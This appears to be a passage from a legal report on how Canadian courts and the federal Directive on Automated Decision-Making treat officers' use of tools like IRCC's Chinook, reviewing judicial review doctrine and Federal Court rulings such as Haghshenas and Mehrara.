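The 2023 text of the directive does not create an appeal for refused clients, but it entitles them to notice of existing options such as reconsideration, a statutory appeal or judicial review. In *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, written weeks after the directive took effect, Karanicolas (2019) criticized the lack of a formal process for people to report biased or otherwise faulty results. Logging complaints, as the government proposed in 2024, would help the department find faults but would not entitle the client to an answer.

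Most court rulings on assisted decisions come from immigration cases. To challenge a refusal, an applicant first needs the officer's reasons, which are often in file notes because the refusal letter uses standard wording. Tao, the immigration lawyer whom Kaye interviewed, reports in the law thesis *Fair Process* (2025) that IRCC began a pilot on 30 July 2025 to send the officer's final note with the refusal. The copies have no time stamp and do not show whether the officer used Chinook.

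Applicants who want more than the refusal letter have to ask for it. In the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the judge saw nothing wrong with IRCC sending the letter without the officer's notes. Quoting an earlier case, he added that applicants who find the letter's reasons inadequate should request fuller reasons under Rule 9 of the court's immigration rules before challenging them in court. Applicants can get other records through access to information requests, but Tao describes these as slow and says IRCC redacts details of triage.

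### What the court examines

In judicial review, a court examines whether a decision was lawful, reasonable and fairly made. Immigration applicants need the Federal Court's permission, called leave, before it will hear the full case.

Reasonableness concerns the decision itself. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, the officer's reasoning must be coherent, and the facts and the law must justify the result. The judge starts from the written reasons and reweighs the evidence only in unusual circumstances. An officer may therefore find a business plan unconvincing even if it would have convinced the judge. But if the officer writes that there is no plan, and the plan is in the file, the judge may well find the decision unreasonable.

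Procedural fairness concerns how the officer reached the decision. Officers owe visa and work permit applicants only a light duty of fairness because foreigners have no unqualified right to enter Canada. They usually don't have to warn applicants of a coming refusal or discuss weaknesses in the application with them. They may have to if they doubt the applicant's honesty or documents, so using software to flag possible fraud could raise a fairness problem that using it to rearrange a spreadsheet would not.

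An applicant who wins normally gets a new decision from a different officer, who can refuse again for better reasons. Judicial review also misses some mistakes. *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, a 2023 post by the legal scholar Paul Daly on Administrative Law Matters, points out that nobody challenges a favourable decision and that courts rarely review a regulator's choice to open a file on someone. The directive does cover opening an investigation, so in that respect it extends further than judicial review.

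### Delegation and fettering

If a statute gives a power to a particular official, that official cannot delegate it to another person or a machine unless the statute allows it. Legislatures have sometimes given this permission in advance, as Parliament did for immigration in section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act. Daly notes that such a provision removes only the objection about delegation, and the decision must still be fair and reasonable.

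He also describes an Australian case, *Pintarich*, in which most of the judges held that a computer-generated letter was not a "decision" because nobody had reached a conclusion through a mental process. Torkin Manes' *When AI starts making administrative decisions* includes how far a Canadian tribunal may delegate to AI in its list of largely unresolved questions.

A second rule forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, or bind it in advance. An officer may consult a guideline or a score but must remain willing to depart from it. An officer who refused every flagged applicant as a matter of course would break this rule, even if the officer personally signed each refusal.

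McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm does not exercise discretion. He sees a threat in how automation changes the relationships between the officials who do. A court that accepted this would focus on the people who wrote the software's rules rather than on the software, and ask whether the officer could still disagree with them.

### Whether a breach of the directive helps a challenger

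A breach of the directive is probably not enough on its own to overturn a decision. Daly classes the directive as soft law, meaning rules that guide conduct without binding anyone in court. He adds that it carries no sanctions, which overlooks the government's internal measures. According to DLA Piper's *How artificial intelligence will change administrative law* (2023), the directive has legal force only where it informs existing administrative law duties. A 2026 law-firm article on Mondaq is a little more hopeful for applicants, because courts can use government policies to judge whether a decision was reasonable, so a department's failure to follow the directive could count against the department.

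If a department sends a Level II refusal without a meaningful explanation, the client could argue that the reasons do not satisfy *Vavilov* and cite the directive as the government's own standard for an explanation. The client could also rely on legitimate expectations, a doctrine under which courts may hold a public body to a clear promise about procedure. A published rule that a human will make the final decision somewhat resembles such a promise, though a court might answer that the Treasury Board addressed the rule to departments, not the public. A missing AIA would be harder to use because the client would have to connect it to a particular refusal.

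These arguments remain largely untested. The *Haghshenas* judgment does not cite the directive or an AIA. Neither does the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), which examines Chinook in far more detail. This may be partly because IRCC maintains that Chinook falls outside the directive.

Teresa Scassa, a law professor, published an early legal critique of the directive, *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021). Daly draws on it for several gaps:

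- The directive does not anticipate problems of unlawful delegation.
- It requires a human decision only at the higher impact levels.
- It does not address automation bias among officers, although peer review is meant to catch bias in the system itself.

Daly adds that giving people notice of a system is not the same as giving them a chance to respond. He also doubts that the impact levels identify the decisions that need human judgment. His example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. Its effects were reversible, so it might not have scored as high-impact.

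Some of this criticism is out of date. Daly described the directive as limited to external services, but the April 2023 amendments had just changed that, and the 2025 questionnaire covers training on automation bias. The delegation gap also seems less serious than the others, because the Treasury Board cannot authorize a delegation that a statute forbids, and the directive already requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage.

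Later writers mostly build on Scassa's critique but disagree about what should follow from it. The law firms think courts could give the directive some effect through existing doctrine. Daly favours a specialized watchdog, while Tao wants procedural protections written into the immigration statute.

Quebec and Alberta have legislated some protections, but neither province's law governs federal departments. According to the law firm Blakes (2026), people in Quebec can ask for the main reasons behind a fully automated decision and present their case to someone who can review the decision. That right would not cover a decision in which an officer took part. Alberta requires public bodies to give notice even when a system only makes recommendations or predictions.

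### *Haghshenas* and the claims that failed

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for an entrepreneur's work permit to start an elevator and escalator business. An officer in Ankara refused the application in March 2022. The officer called his revenue projections speculative, noted that he had shown no evidence of clients, and was not satisfied that he would leave Canada when the permit ended.

Haghshenas argued that the refusal was based on artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook, and could not be reasonable until IRCC explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Brown dismissed the case. He found that an officer had made the decision, although it "had input assembled by artificial intelligence". He held that the outcome depended on whether the refusal was reasonable, whether or not AI was used, and that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

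Fasken's *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023) calls this the first reported Canadian decision on AI assistance in administrative decisions. The decision rests on little evidence. Prehar's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* notes that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works and that the government did not rebut the applicant's description. HR Insider's *Is a decision maker's use of AI unfair* contrasts the judge's reference to AI with the government's statement that Chinook does not use any. Tao adds that the refusal did not mention Chinook, so it is uncertain whether the officer used it.

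The remark about process is also too broad if read literally. Procedural fairness is about process, and a court can set aside a sensible-looking decision because the person never had a fair hearing. The International Bar Association article interprets the case more narrowly, as holding that a general objection to Chinook is not enough.

Other applicants then lost on similar grounds. In *Raja* (2023), another entrepreneur argued that his application was not properly assessed because Chinook extracted information and generated notes in "a fraction of the time". Justice Ahmed replied that the applicant was free to show how the tool had made the process unfair in his own case, but had offered no evidence that it had. In *Jamali*, later that year, Justice Little found the claims about a lack of human input and oversight speculative.

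Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), in which members of one family received largely identical decisions. The court thought this natural because the family members had relied on the same documents, and it found no evidence that Chinook had replaced the officer.

Judges have examined the tool less closely than the number of these rulings suggests. According to Tao, one lawyer argued most of the early cases, with nearly identical submissions. That lawyer, Afshin Yazdani, has since reported in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (2026) that the court in *Kamyab* (2026) upheld a refusal in the same entrepreneur category and rejected a claim of "mass refusal".

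Many other Canadian judgments mention AI for different reasons. Canadian Lawyer's *AI on trial* tracks 388 decisions, some of which concern citations invented by a language model. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) summarizes *Hussein* (2025), a Federal Court ruling on that problem. An applicant's lawyer had used an AI research tool without telling the court or checking the tool's citations, some of which did not exist. The ruling concerns what lawyers must disclose and verify, and has no bearing on how officers use software.

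### Refusals that failed on their reasons

Applicants have done better when they challenged the officer's written reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the notes on a refused study permit were largely stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond said such phrases are acceptable if the court can see that the officer considered the facts. He set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical.

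The same judge decided *Khosravi* that week. The applicant had explained her study plan and change of career, but the officer's reasons did not address what she said. The file recorded the use of Chinook, but the judge said he did not know whether the tool had caused the problem. He warned that if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable.

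In *Barre* (2022), an earlier case that Daly describes, the government wanted to cancel two people's refugee status because photo comparisons supposedly showed they were Kenyan students and not Somali refugees. They objected that the comparisons had probably come from facial recognition, which is unreliable for Black women. The decision-maker cancelled their status anyway, and Justice Go overturned the decision, mainly because it did not give adequate reasons for refusing to look into the technology. Unlike the Chinook applicants, these two could point to a specific piece of evidence against them that they believed software had produced.

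*Bista* (2026) also helps applicants. Canadian Lawyer reports that the Federal Court sent back a Nepali woman's study permit refusal because the reasons given by the immigration minister's counsel couldn't replace the officer's own. If an officer relies on a template that doesn't explain the result, government lawyers cannot fill in the missing reasoning at the hearing.

### *Mehrara* and the missing records

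Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, wanted to do a master's in management at a Canadian university and bring her son. Her production business had closed during the pandemic, and she explained in detail how the degree would help her run a new one. The officer saw no logical progression in the plan and thought that travelling with her son weakened her ties to Iran, although her husband was staying there.

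Justice Battista set both refusals aside in October 2024. The officer had not explained why the detailed study plan was unconvincing, or why leaving a husband behind gave Mehrara too little reason to return.

Her arguments about Chinook failed. She claimed that the tool had fettered the officer's discretion. As evidence, she pointed to IRCC's failure to produce user manuals, the similarity between the officer's affidavit and another officer's, and her estimate of the time available for the file. The judge called this speculative. She also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers have considered all the evidence. The judge refused, but said that applicants can rebut the presumption without the officer's whole file by showing that the reasons don't address something important.

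The applicants also wanted the officer's Chinook working notes, any risk indicators and the spreadsheets. The judge treated working notes as passing thoughts that the final reasons had replaced. No risk indicator appeared on the file, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were. Apart from the working notes, the spreadsheets only arranged information that was also in the main system.

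He held that none of this was relevant because no connection had been established between the officer's error and Chinook. But applicants may be unable to establish a connection without the records. Karas similarly complains that applicants carry the burden of proof while the information they need is often unavailable. This did not harm Mehrara, because the written reasons were bad enough for her to win. It would matter more to an applicant whose refusal was well written but whose file the officer had barely read.

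The judge left room for a different result in other cases. He wrote that IRCC's daily deletion of Chinook material "may not reflect best practice", and that such records might be needed elsewhere, particularly where a risk indicator is present. In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the ruling for Administrative Law Matters, Daly sums up what applicants are entitled to learn about the software as "not much at all". He suggests that critics focus on access requests and changes to the law.

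### The government's case for office support

The government sees Chinook as a better-organized file. IRCC built it in 2018 to handle a growing number of applications, and officers have always worked with summaries, checklists and standard letters. On this view, the layout of the screen should not matter if the officer has the power to decide and gives sound reasons. *Mehrara* supports much of this. Justice Battista compared the tool to an information management system and thought judicial review would become unworkable if officers had to produce every passing note. Daly adds that the law generally keeps a decision-maker's deliberations private unless there is some sign of unlawfulness.

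The case is weaker where software flags risks or supplies the wording of a refusal. One Chinook module offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can edit. Tao reports that the Treasury Board Secretariat told IRCC that risk flags in another module might amount to automated decision-making. He also says Chinook now uses AI to generate case notes. If he is right, that would weaken the factual basis of *Mehrara*, in which the judge limited his description to the tool's "current iteration".

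Tao is not a neutral observer, since he gave expert evidence for the applicants in *Mehrara*, and the judge disregarded parts of his 1,105-page affidavit as argument. But his claims about the Secretariat's feedback cite government records, which others can check.

### What "an officer decided" leaves open

Courts most often respond to these challenges by finding that an officer made the decision. This mainly establishes that someone with the legal authority to refuse the application did so. In immigration cases, even that point matters less than it seems to, because the statute allows automated systems to make decisions.

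An officer's full authority over a decision does not show how much the software influenced it. The officer can still see only part of the file, follow a flag without question, or approve a batch of refusals in one action. The directive's rule for Levels III and IV has the same limit.

To show that a review was only formal, an applicant would need records like these:

| Record | What it could show | Likely obstacle |
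|---|---|---|
| Times at which the officer opened each document | Whether the officer looked at key evidence before refusing | IRCC may not keep them in a usable form |
| Log of files decided together | Whether the officer refused a batch in one action | Other applicants' files raise privacy concerns |
| Template reasons and the officer's edits | Whether the officer adapted the reasons to the case | The final note shows only the finished text |
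| Risk indicators and their source | Whether outside information counted against the applicant | The applicant may not know that one exists |
| Working notes | What the officer noticed or overlooked | IRCC deletes them daily, and *Mehrara* held them irrelevant |
| Triage stream and instructions to officers | Whether the officer expected a weak application | IRCC redacts triage details |

If the logs showed that an officer refused 40 students in one action after opening only six of their study plans, the other 34 would have strong evidence that nobody had considered their plans. A log showing that the officer opened every document but decided quickly would be much weaker evidence.

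The applicant should raise the software at the start of the case. In *Mehrara* the judge assessed which records were relevant based on the original application, which had focused on the officer's reasons. He said the proper way to seek missing records is a motion under Rule 17, which governs the official record that IRCC must give the court. The applicants had not brought one because they believed the material no longer existed. But he indicated that if a motion produces nothing, the court can consider the missing information when deciding whether the department has justified its decision.

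IRCC may hold better evidence about Chinook than any applicant could assemble. According to Tao, the department offered to complete an AIA and a Gender-based Analysis Plus for the tool, and was concerned that early data suggested a discrepancy in outcomes. It had published neither document by August 2025. A difference in refusal rates would give a court a reason to ask for the records behind a particular refusal, though it would not prove that the software caused that refusal.
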